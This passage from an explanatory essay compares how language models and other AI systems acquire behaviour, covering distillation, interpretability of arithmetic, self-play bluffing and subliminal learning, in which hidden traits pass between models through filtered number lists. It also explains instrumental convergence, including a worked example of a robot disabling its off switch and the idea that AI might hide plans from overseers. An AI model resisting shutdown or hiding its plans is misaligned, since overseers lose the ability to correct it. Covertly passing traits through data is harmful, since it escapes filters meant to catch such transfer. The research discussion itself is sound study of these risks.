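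With its parameters frozen, the transformer improved from one attempt to the next in rooms it had never seen. A second transformer, trained only on the program's expert play, mostly failed to improve. The first transformer learned well only when its input could hold two to four whole attempts. A harder task, with a hidden key and a hidden door, had 6,561 possible arrangements. Training included fewer than 2,000 of them, but the first transformer performed almost as well as possible on a mostly unseen set.

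*Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) explains that this might transmit the learning process because the network has to approximate how the source improves in order to predict each action correctly. But another mechanism might also predict the actions. A critical post, *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper*, suggests that much of the improvement may come from copying an earlier attempt that went well, because that rule is so easy.

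That rule would work well in Dark Room, since an agent that has found the goal once by chance only has to return to it. Another of Laskin and colleagues' tests partly answers the objection. The network chose among ten slot-machine arms, and the rewarding arms were odd-numbered 95 percent of the time in training but even-numbered 95 percent of the time in the test. It still did nearly as well as the source, so it can't have been following a fixed preference for odd arms, though it could still have been repeating whichever choice had just been rewarded.

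Repeating what worked is a simple form of learning, so the transformer did acquire something that the expert recordings could not give it. But it did not acquire the source's own procedure. In Dark Room, the source learned by adjusting its parameters, while the transformer relied on the attempts still in its context. The transformer also needed much less practice than the source, whereas a faithful copy would have learned more slowly. Laskin and colleagues attribute the transformer's speed to the source's use of 100 copies of its agent that learned together. Each copy's record showed faster progress than its own experience could explain, and the transformer learned to improve at the recorded pace.

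### How Claude adds

The human mind is a harder source to compare with a learner, because no one knows most of its procedures in detail, but people can state some of them, such as the school method of addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, and together they gave 95.

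When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The model had learned to give this explanation from human text, which contains many like it. It had learned to calculate separately, using a different computation that gives the same results. Although many schoolbooks set out the source's procedure step by step, training on such text taught the model to describe the procedure without making it the method the model used to add without writing out the steps.

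The researchers studied a simplified replacement that only approximates the model, and they reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But Vafa and colleagues cite other work from 2024 that also found language models doing arithmetic with a collection of heuristics. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because many adults estimate before they calculate, and some would describe the school method even if they had used a shortcut.

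The same study found a case that looks more human. When the model was asked to complete a rhyming couplet about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the researchers found the word "rabbit" represented inside the network at the start of the line that ends with it. Poets also choose rhymes in advance, so the mechanisms match at a coarse level. A model can therefore work as people do on one task but not another, and the difference cannot be determined from its output.

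### Predicting people's choices

Ordinary pretraining includes few records of people making a series of small decisions. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained an existing language model further on such records, written out as text, covering more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than existing psychological models did.

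Those older models are explicit theories that might specify, for example, how much a person raises her estimate of a slot machine's payout after a win. Centaur predicts better but does not come with a theory, and critics have asked whether its success shows anything about how people choose.

O'Grady (2025) reported some objections to Centaur in *Science*. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. It could also give reaction times of one millisecond, which no human could achieve. The digit test is useful because it goes outside the range of the training experiments. Centaur has the whole list in its input, so it could predict people's memory lapses without sharing the limit that causes them.

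A team at Zhejiang University raised a different doubt, according to Neuroscience News. The team replaced the task descriptions with an instruction to choose a particular option, but Centaur often kept giving the answers that fitted the original experiments. This suggests that it had learned patterns specific to those experiments, and that some of its accuracy did not depend on understanding the tasks.

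Musslick (2025) distinguishes simulating behavior from explaining its mechanism. A simulator need not explain anything. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins very well without modeling how they fold. But a simulator of people should at least reproduce experimentally established patterns when it generates its own behavior, and Musslick concludes that Centaur does not yet do so reliably. Predicting a person's next choice is easier than generating behavior, because the model is given all the person's previous choices.

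Centaur may still help researchers find mechanisms. Binz and colleagues used it to identify predictable choices that a simple theory had missed, and arrived at a better theory, in which people combine several rules of thumb. The explanation comes from the new theory rather than from Centaur, and no one has yet shown that Centaur contains those rules.

### What brain recordings can show

Researchers can also compare a model's internal activity with a brain's. People read or listen to sentences in a scanner, and a language model processes the same sentences. The researchers fit a formula that predicts the brain's responses from the model's activity, then test it on new sentences. If the predictions are good, they say the model and the brain are aligned.

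*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi et al., EMNLP 2025) followed this alignment through training, comparing models of eight sizes at 34 stages with recordings from the brain's language network, a set of regions that respond selectively to language. Alignment tracked the models' command of grammar more closely than their world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving throughout training. Once the models predicted words better than people do, further gains in prediction no longer came with closer alignment. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) also found that alignment rises and falls during training instead of increasing steadily.

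These results count against a simple form of the continuity view, on which a model that predicts human text better must be more like the human brain. They don't settle what alignment means where it does occur. If we could record the two clerks' brain activity as they added 47 and 85, a formula could probably predict some of one clerk's activity from the other's, because both have to keep the same two numbers in mind even though they add by different methods. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) cites Antonello and Huth for a similar interpretation of the real studies, that models and brains represent similar features of language without necessarily computing for the same purpose. Some of the alignment may be even less meaningful, since a model's activity might predict the brain's merely because both change with sentence length.

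According to the same 2026 paper, Tuckute and colleagues went beyond correlation by using a language model to find sentences that would strongly excite or suppress the language network. The sentences had the predicted effects on people, which would be hard to explain if the alignment were an accident of the original recordings. But the researchers varied only the sentences, not any step inside the brain or the model, so their result supports shared representations more than shared procedures. Because the language network is specialized for language, we would also learn little from a close match there about how a person plans a deception.

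### Cousins, or children of prediction

Chandra Sripada, a professor of philosophy and psychiatry at the University of Michigan, thinks the similarities go deeper. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll (*Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins*, Carroll 2026), he grants that counting similarities and differences in behavior settles little. He looks instead for effects that psychologists have documented for decades and partly explained. Language models, for example, show two effects known from human memory. People who hear a list of words remember the first and last ones best, and recalling one word tends to bring the next one to mind.

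Sripada's best evidence comes from a version of the Stroop test, in which people have to suppress a habitual response. His laboratory gave a small model, Gemma 2B, the text "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is" and let it continue. The habitual answer is "red". The researchers then added a rule that swapped the names of two colors, so the model had to say "blue". They found one set of pathways in the network that pushed toward the habitual answer and another that applied the rule. Extra training could strengthen the habit. The model followed the rule less well when the rule was very long, but only where the rule and the habit conflicted, as Sripada would expect in people.

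This goes well beyond matching outputs, because the researchers located the competing pathways and predicted the effects of interfering with them. Sripada connects the result to the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. But the match is coarse, because any system that has learned a strong habit and can also follow a new instruction needs some way for one to override the other. Determining whether the model does this the way a brain does would require a finer comparison, and Sripada says that psychologists lack a detailed account of how the slow process works in people.

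Carroll thinks the similarity arises because brains and language models both learn by prediction, which produces this organization in both. If so, the model did not get the organization from people and would have developed something similar from any sufficiently rich material. Carroll therefore suggests a comparison with convergent evolution. One way to test this would be to train the same kind of network on data that no human mind produced, such as records from a simulated world, and look for the same two pathways.

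Carroll had been impressed by mistakes that no person would make, such as miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". Sripada replied that models receive words as tokens and seldom deal with single letters, so this failure comes more from their input than from their thinking. Carroll then described a question that language models had answered wrongly, which was whether someone who wants to wash his car should drive or walk to a car wash 500 feet away, and Sripada admitted that he had been about to say "walk".

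R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues found mistakes that are harder to explain away. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), they reasoned that a system trained to predict words should do better when the right answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which each letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51 percent of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13 percent of the time when it was improbable, although the decoding steps are the same. A year later, they tested OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering. It did far better than GPT-4 overall, but it was still more accurate when the answer was probable.

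People also read a familiar sentence more easily than a strange one, so sensitivity to likelihood does not by itself distinguish models from people. But someone who knows the shift and works letter by letter can decode nonsense about as reliably as a proverb. GPT-4's failures suggest that it was not decoding letter by letter, or that its predictions about the sentence kept interfering. Sripada and McCoy both attribute their findings to learning by prediction. Sripada expects this to make models more like people, because he thinks people learn by prediction too, while McCoy and colleagues use it to find where models and people differ. Both can be right about different tasks. Neither finding suggests that the models inherited a procedure from the people whose text they learned to predict.

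## Imitation between models that share an ancestor

Comparing language models with each other can show what common descent adds to imitation, whereas comparing them with humans can't, because humans and models have no common ancestor. Developers often make several models from one. They also train models, called students, on the outputs of other models, called teachers, in a practice called distillation. Researchers can train two students on the same teacher's outputs, one that shares an ancestor with the teacher and one that doesn't, and compare what each acquires.

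### Copied weights

To make a model for a new purpose, developers usually copy the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) of a base model and train the copy further, which is called fine-tuning. If two companies fine-tune the same base model, and it has a group of neurons that responds to French, both new models start with that group in the same place in the network. Because both models inherited the group, the two copies are homologous in an almost literal sense.

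Models inherit more directly than animals do. An embryo has to build each trait again, while a copied network arrives finished, and fine-tuning may add little to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe a common method, LoRA, that freezes each inherited table of weights, W₀, and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Training adjusts only A and B, two thin tables whose product has the same shape as W₀. The rank r is their width, and α helps set the strength of the correction. If W₀ has 3,584 rows and columns, it holds about 12.8 million numbers, while A and B at rank 8 together hold about 57,000. Even a small correction can change what an inherited part does, so models that share weights may still behave differently. But someone who has found a mechanism in a base model knows where to look for it in the model's descendants.

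Developers do not always disclose which base model they used, but *PhyloLM* (2024), by Yax and colleagues, infers family trees of models from their outputs, treating prompts as genes. These trees are a limited guide to what the models have in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) applied the method to 30 models and found that closeness on its measure was at best weakly related to giving the same wrong answers. A model trained on an unrelated model's text may also appear related to it without having any of its weights.

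### Owls in lists of numbers

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their study in 2026. In the main experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it named owls much more often than before.

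Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment using Qwen2.5-7B and a preference for cats. Before training, the model named cats in 3.1 percent of 2,000 answers. After training on numbers from a teacher instructed to love cats, it named them in 91.1 percent. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without that instruction, named cats in 2.9 percent, so training on numbers alone does not explain the increase.

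The filter removed words but could have missed a code that a careful reader might notice. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues looked for such a code, partly by having other language models judge the data, and that none of their methods identified the trait. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning. But it generally did not occur when the teacher and student came from different base models, and Cloud and colleagues concluded that a shared base was necessary.

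### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains this. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates it in a few steps. Let θ₀ be the base model's weights. Training the teacher on the trait shifts its weights by a small amount Δ, to θ₀ + Δ. The student starts at θ₀ and learns to match the teacher's outputs on an unrelated task, such as writing numbers.

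At the start, the difference between their outputs is approximately JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. To reduce the difference, the student's first training step moves its weights by

δ = c JᵀJΔ

where c is a small positive number. The factor Jᵀ turns the difference in outputs into a change in weights, giving the largest changes to the weights that would do most to close the gap. To find out whether this step leads toward the teacher, we multiply the two movements weight by weight and add up the products. A positive total means that the movements point partly the same way:

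Δ · δ = c ‖JΔ‖²

The right side is a square, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's training did not change its outputs on the unrelated task at all. Otherwise the student moves partly toward the teacher. If Δ was a training step that made the teacher name owls more often, a small enough movement partly in that direction makes the student name them more often too.

A toy network has two weights, u and v, which both start at 0. Its tendency to name owls is 3u + v, and its tendency to write the number 7 is u − v. Training the teacher on owls moves its weights to (0.3, 0.1), which raises its owl tendency to 1 and its 7 tendency to 0.2. A student that also starts at (0, 0) and copies only the 7s moves to (0.1, −0.1), the nearest point where its 7 tendency is also 0.2. This raises its owl tendency from 0 to 0.2, although it never trained on owls.

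A student that starts at (1, 0) has a 7 tendency of 1, which it has to reduce to match the teacher's. It matches exactly when it moves to (0.6, 0.4), but this also lowers its owl tendency from 3 to 2.2. Most of the gap it closed came from its different starting weights, and little from what the teacher had learned about owls.

The theorem assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights, that the teacher's training changed its weights only slightly, and that the student takes one small step of ordinary gradient descent. It guarantees the direction of that step but not how much of the trait the student acquires, and it does not cover the thousands of steps in real training.

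Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many training steps in small networks that read handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned the digits. The student started with the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It then classified 55 percent of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

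The student's training steps were almost unrelated to learning digits, but 78 percent of them pointed very slightly in a direction that improved digit reading. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component, the student's accuracy fell to 10 percent, although it copied the spare outputs as well as before. In a similar experiment by Li and colleagues, the student reached 75 percent accuracy with the teacher's starting weights and 9.5 percent with different ones.

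A shared starting point is not always enough for a student to acquire its teacher's trait, because the outputs it copies may contain almost no information about that trait. Zhang and Chen trained networks to recognize both digits and clothing, then trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. They trained students that started as copies of the original network to match only the teacher's digit outputs. In one narrow network, the student made the clothing mistake about 41 percent as often as the teacher. In convolutional networks, which process an image in small patches, effectively none of the mistake passed to the student.

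### What the student already had

Researchers have proposed several explanations for how numbers can pass a liking for an animal from one language model to another. One was that a model links certain numbers with animal names, so that making "owl" more likely also makes particular numbers more likely. A later team excluded the linked numbers from the training data, and the trait still passed.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace most of the effect to one direction in the network's internal activity. They found it by averaging the difference in activity between a model instructed to love cats and the same model with a neutral instruction. When they removed this direction while the teacher wrote its numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. The preference did pass when they left out the instruction and instead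 pushed the teacher's activity along the direction. Training had shifted the student's activity in nearly the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of its new liking for cats.

Pushing a model's activity in this direction makes it talk more about cats and also changes which numbers it chooses, in ways unrelated to cats. A student in which the direction has the same side effects can reproduce the changed numbers by shifting in that direction, which makes it talk more about cats too. In another model, the side effects are different. When Blank and colleagues pushed a model called OLMo in its own directions for various traits, it got worse at predicting the numbers of Qwen teachers with those traits.

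If the link depends on accidents in the weights, adding more accidents should strengthen it. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The preference passed 1.9 times as strongly as without the noise in a Gemma model, and 1.3 times as strongly in a Llama model. Shared accidents are evidence of kinship between models, much as shared copying mistakes are between manuscripts, but in the models they also carry the trait.

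Even so, the student inherits its machinery for talking about cats from the base model, not from the numbers. Blank and colleagues could not make Qwen name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs by pushing its activity in the corresponding directions, and its students did not acquire preferences for those animals from numbers either. Subliminal learning resembles contagious laughter in that the student must already be able to produce the behavior. The teacher's numbers determine which tendency grows stronger.

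The acquired preference can also depend on the introduction used in training. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, each time with an introduction stating that the model was ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in up to 98 percent of its answers about animals when given the same introduction, but in about 1 percent when given Qwen's usual one.

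Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, because it peaked at certain ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. When they chose the best learning rate for each rank, the effect weakened steadily as the rank increased. With about 25,800 lists of numbers, a rank-1 student named cats 87 percent of the time. A student with all its weights trained did so 3 percent of the time, and needed far more data to acquire the preference. They think restricting the changes favors simple solutions, which express the teacher's trait more strongly.

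### When the trait reaches a stranger

Later work has shown that a shared base is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared pairs of small models, mostly from the Pythia family, that varied in how closely they were related. For each pair, they counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured how much those students gained over their matched controls.

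| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Their median gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Preferences can therefore pass between unrelated models through numbers, but the effect is usually small. It was much larger in a few unrelated pairs, and one student gained 61 points, but the strongest results often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Relatedness between models is a matter of degree, as it is in biology. Much less transferred between two models that began with identical random weights and then trained separately than between two copies of a finished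 model.

In another experiment, Tang and colleagues let the student write ordinary text and trained it to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Related pairs had no consistent advantage over unrelated ones. But those probabilities included animal names, so the trait was partly visible in the training data. When the researchers used only the teacher's most likely tokens and removed the animal names, almost none of the preference passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one, though some still passed between copies of the same model.

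The best-known reports of transfer between model families also involve visible content. In the phantom transfer experiments, a teacher model with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered ordinary requests. The researchers deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the preference, but students from other families still acquired it. Feng and colleagues report that people and language models could often identify the preference from the remaining answers.

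A hidden trait can pass to a student without any text from the teacher. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own writing, scored by a judge with a hidden preference. The student acquired that preference, but the researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model.

Visible skills pass between unrelated models much more easily than hidden traits do. Developers routinely use distillation to give a small, cheap model much of a larger model's ability. If the student has fewer layers than the teacher, it can't have all the same parts in the same places, so it must organize the skill at least somewhat differently. It may still follow broadly similar steps.

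### What a human writer can pass on

A person and a network have no θ₀ in common, so the theorem does not apply to them. If an owl lover wrote out thousands of random numbers, a model trained on them might pick up that person's habits in choosing numbers, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to name owls more often. The same holds for the people who score a model's answers during post-training. Their scores can teach the model what they openly reward, but they share no starting weights with the model that would let it pick up their other traits.

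The weak transfer between unrelated networks means this route may not be completely closed. But those networks were all transformers trained on large collections of text, and a brain differs from them far more than they differ from one another.

A learner can also pick up faint signals through their meaning. Hadley and Gultepe imagine a cat-loving model that writes more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. A human cat lover might do the same, and any learner that knew the saying could in principle connect the nines to cats. This route requires shared knowledge but not shared weights, so it can work between people and models.

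People write openly about how to deceive, so a model can learn the methods from the content of human text without any hidden signal, as a student model can learn a skill from an unrelated teacher. But the model has to develop its own mechanisms for deception, whereas a student model that acquires a liking for owls from numbers its teacher generated already has the teacher's mechanisms.

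## Strategic behavior that arises without human examples

People and machines can also act alike because they face the same problem and it has few good solutions. Any capable player of a game that rewards bluffing will learn to bluff, even if it has never seen a human do so. If much of human strategy arises this way, a language model's strategies may resemble ours because of convergence rather than shared ancestry or copying.

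### How often to bluff with a jack

In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn devised a version of poker small enough to solve completely, and showed that bluffing can follow from arithmetic. He noted in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* that people generally thought psychological matters such as bluffing made poker impossible to analyze mathematically.

The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each ante one chip and draw a card. The first player can check, which means betting nothing, or bet one chip. If she checks, the second player can bet one chip or check too, in which case the higher card wins. Anyone who faces a bet can fold and lose the ante, or call by matching the bet, after which the higher card wins.

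If the first player checks and the second player has the king, he always bets, since he can't lose. If he has the jack, he loses his ante by checking, because his card is the lowest. He can win only by betting as though he had the king, and only if the first player has the queen and folds.

Let b be the probability that he bets with the jack. When she has the queen, he is equally likely to have the jack or the king, so for every bet he makes with a king he makes b bets with a jack. Compared with folding, calling loses her one more chip against a king but wins her the three chips on the table against a jack. Calling and folding are equally good when

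3 × b = 1 × 1

which gives b = 1/3.

If he bluffed with the jack less than one time in three, she would do best to fold every queen, and he would then do better to bluff than to check. After she checks, she has the queen at least half the time, so a bluff would lose him at most half a chip on average, while checking with the jack loses a whole one. If he bluffed more than one time in three, she would do best to call with every queen, and each bluff would lose two chips instead of one. So each player's strategy can be a best reply to the other's only if he bluffs exactly one time in three. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium.

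The rate depends on the stakes. As long as the bet is less than twice the ante, the same reasoning gives

b = bet / (2 × ante + bet)

Halving the bet lowers the bluffing rate to one in five. When the bet is twice the ante, Kuhn found an equilibrium in which the second player never bluffs. The players' history and psychology don't appear in the formula, so two strangers who had mastered the game would bluff at the same rate. But the formula assumes an opponent who punishes mistakes, and against someone who folds every queen, the second player should bluff every time.

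The first player also has more than one optimal strategy. Kuhn found that she can bluff with the jack at any rate from zero to one in three, provided she bets with the king three times as often, and her average loss is always 1/18 of a chip per hand. The second player's optimal bluffing rate is fixed at one in three, so finding two second players who bluff at that rate tells us nothing about whether one taught the other. But if two first players both bluff 21 percent of the time, we might suspect a connection, as scholars do when two manuscripts contain the same odd mistake.

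The payoffs also don't determine how a player arrives at the right bluffing rate. The second player could do the calculation above, or roll a die and bluff on a one or a two. With the die, he would deceive opponents as effectively as any expert at this game, without considering what they believe.

### Learning to bluff from wins and losses

Kuhn could solve his game by hand. For larger games, researchers often use self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself and shifts toward whatever wins. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a program called DeepNash that builds on this rule:

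rate of change of π(a) = π(a) × [Q(a) − Q̄]

Here π(a) is the probability of choosing action a, Q(a) is that action's average payoff against the current opponent, and Q̄ is the average payoff over all actions, weighted by their probabilities. The program becomes more likely to choose actions that do better than average. The rule comes from evolutionary game theory, where it describes how successful types spread through a population.

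In Kuhn's game, a program that folded every queen would soon face more bluffs from its copy, because bluffing would win more chips. Calling would then become the better choice, and bluffing would decline. Under this rule alone, the rates of bluffing and calling can keep cycling. DeepNash therefore also adjusts the rewards to keep each new strategy close to a reference strategy, which it updates from time to time. Together, these adjustments and updates move its play toward an equilibrium.

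Poker programs have beaten professionals without learning from human games. In January 2017, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus finished a 20-day match of 120,000 hands about $1.77 million in chips ahead of four leading players, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. GeekWire quotes Brown and Sandholm's statement in *Science* that Libratus's techniques used no human data or expert knowledge. Facebook AI (2019) announced in July that Pluribus had beaten professionals at six-player poker after learning through self-play, with no examples or guidance on strategy.

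These programs played differently from humans in some ways. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that Libratus made aggressive overbets (bets larger than the pot) at a time when the best human players did not. Carnegie Mellon University lists "donk betting" among the surprising features of Pluribus's play. A player donk bets by ending one round with a call and opening the next with a bet. Most people avoid this because they consider it weak.

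Stratego hides much more information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and can see where the opponent's pieces are but not what they are. In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked online matches against expert human players, although it had never trained on a human game. In one match, it chased an opponent's 8 with a low-ranking Scout, as if the Scout were a 10, the highest piece. The opponent attacked the Scout with a Spy, the one piece suited to capturing a 10, and lost the Spy. In another match, DeepNash moved its real 10 in a way that looked like a bluff, and the opponent lost an 8 by attacking it.

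Perolat and colleagues say they use words such as "bluffing" for convenience, to describe the play as a human observer might. They gave DeepNash no separate component for estimating the opponent's hidden pieces, though its network may have learned to do something similar.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, did include such a component. Their program, Ataraxos, also learned through self-play alone, but before each move it estimates what the hidden pieces might be and plays out several options for each possibility. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, by 15 wins to one, with four draws. It also beat three of the four top-ranked players at Barrage, a shorter version of the game that requires more bluffing.

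The two programs therefore learned to exploit hidden information by different means. Neither design builds in everything people usually mean by planning a bluff. The extra component in Ataraxos estimates which pieces the opponent has, but a person who bluffs also considers what the opponent believes about the bluffer's pieces.

Transformers can also learn strategy this way. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained one to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information, rewarding it only for winning. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

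### Go with and without human games

The board game Go allows a closer comparison, because DeepMind built some programs that started from human games and one that did not. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) reports that the earlier AlphaGo first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. A version of it beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. The paper's new program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves. It had the rules and a network suited to the board's grid, but no human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

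Over the centuries, Go players have worked out standard corner sequences, called *joseki*. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered at least five that are common in professional play. Silver and colleagues label them the small avalanche, the knight's move pincer, the 5-3 point press, attach and draw back, and a pincer sequence involving the 3-3 point. It also found the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner where the opponent already has a stone. After 47 hours of training, its most frequent corner sequence was the form of this invasion familiar to professionals. It later replaced that form with a new variation.

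AlphaGo Zero did not learn Go in quite the order that people do. After three hours of training, it was greedily capturing stones, much like a human beginner. But it took far longer to understand ladders, chases that can run across the whole board, which are among the first things people learn.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human games. On a separate set of professional games, its first choice was the move played 54.3 percent of the time. The self-taught network matched the professionals 49.0 percent of the time, although it had never trained on a human move. Some of these matches must be easy, because a threat often has only one sensible answer. Still, agreement with people can reveal little about its source, since the self-taught network learned only to win and yet matched human moves almost as often as the network that had learned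 from them. The self-taught program was also the better player, and defeated the human-trained one within the first day of training.

The two traditions soon mixed. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reports that professionals were already trying AlphaGo's moves in tournaments, including its early 3-3 invasions, without fully understanding why they worked. A professional who plays the same opening as a program today may therefore have copied it from a program.

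### Aims that serve many goals

A similar argument applies outside games. A system whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to design a bridge would both benefit from more computers and money, and neither could finish if it were switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. He argues that many different final goals make the same intermediate aims useful, including acquiring resources and continuing to operate. An AI system might then resist being switched off, or hide its plans from people who would stop it, without having learned to do so from human examples.

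The AI researcher Yann LeCun has objected that people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, which a machine would lack unless someone built them in. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replies that a machine could resist being switched off without them. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so once it is off, so staying on helps it achieve that goal.

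Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and that there is a 10 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.9. If disabling the switch reduces the value by 0.02, the robot can expect 0.98, so a robot that maximizes expected value will disable it. If disabling the switch reduces the value by 0.2, the robot can expect only 0.8 and will leave the switch alone. Russell's reply shows that self-preservation doesn't have to be inherited, but whether it arises depends on how much value the robot loses by disabling the switch, just as bluffing depends on the stakes.

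Whether strategic behavior arises without human examples also depends on what the system can do and foresee. AlphaGo Zero's only actions are moves on a board, so more training at Go would never have led it to protect its power supply. Language models that run programs and send messages can take many more actions, including some that affect their own operation.

### Whether networks come to represent the world alike

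These arguments concern behavior, as in Stratego, where quite different designs can lead to similar play. In 2024, Huh and colleagues made a bolder claim about what happens inside networks, called the Platonic representation hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains, it suggests that as models grow and improve, their internal representations converge on one that reflects the statistical structure of the world, whatever their design and whether they learn from text or images. If human brains also approach this representation, a model could come to resemble a brain internally without inheriting anything from one.

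Huh and colleagues tested the idea with 1,024 pictures and their captions. A vision model processed the pictures, and a language model processed the captions. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbors, the pictures that the vision model represented most similarly, and checked how many were also nearest neighbors in the language model, based on their captions. For example, if a photograph of a sailing boat has ten nearest neighbors in each model and three are the same, its score is 0.3. They reported that stronger language models shared more neighbors with vision models.

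Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the test detects only coarse similarities. In a small collection, the nearest neighbors of a sailing boat may be the few other boats, but in a collection with thousands of boats, the models have to agree on which boats are most alike. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection, agreement held up only if they increased the number of neighbors in proportion. They also report that among recent language models, stronger ones no longer show more agreement.

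According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that larger models can score as more similar merely because they are larger. The researchers corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled items, where any similarity is due to chance. After the correction, similarity in the overall arrangement of the items increased little with model size. Agreement about which items were neighbors still increased, but the models did not come to agree on how far apart those neighbors were.

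The two studies are compatible. As models improve, they seem to agree more about which things belong together, but neither study found that they arrive at one detailed representation. People chose what to photograph and what to mention in the captions used in these tests, so part of the agreement may reflect human interests.

*What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) compares 43 language models and reports that how they process language depends more on their family and generation than on their size or specific design differences. Models in the same family often have similar training data and methods, so a shared history may explain some of the resemblance that seems to come from a shared task.

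*Brain-Language Model Alignment* extends the hypothesis to people. If brains share the ideal representation, whatever brings models closer to one another should also bring them closer to brains. In the brain recordings that AlKhamissi and colleagues studied, alignment did not keep rising as models improved, which is evidence against a simple version of this prediction.

### Convergence needs independent origins

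Some authors already describe language models as products of convergent evolution. *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine* (Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, 2026) argues that training a language model is more like extremely fast evolution in an environment of pure text than like learning, and that convergent evolution explains the models' command of language. The Corpus Mechanica blog post *Does ChatGPT Really Use Language Like You Do?* proposes more cautiously that different systems may reach similar solutions when they face similar challenges, such as resolving ambiguity or connecting words that are far apart in a sentence.

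Even if they are right, we could not infer that models and people process language by the same steps. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) discusses Resnik's thought experiment about aliens with boxes that work in some unknown way. Resnik asks why anyone would expect the boxes' mechanisms to correspond to those of human cognition. The paper defends the use of language models in linguistics, but it accepts that this describes our situation well and supports studying such alien minds as "cognitive xenobiology".

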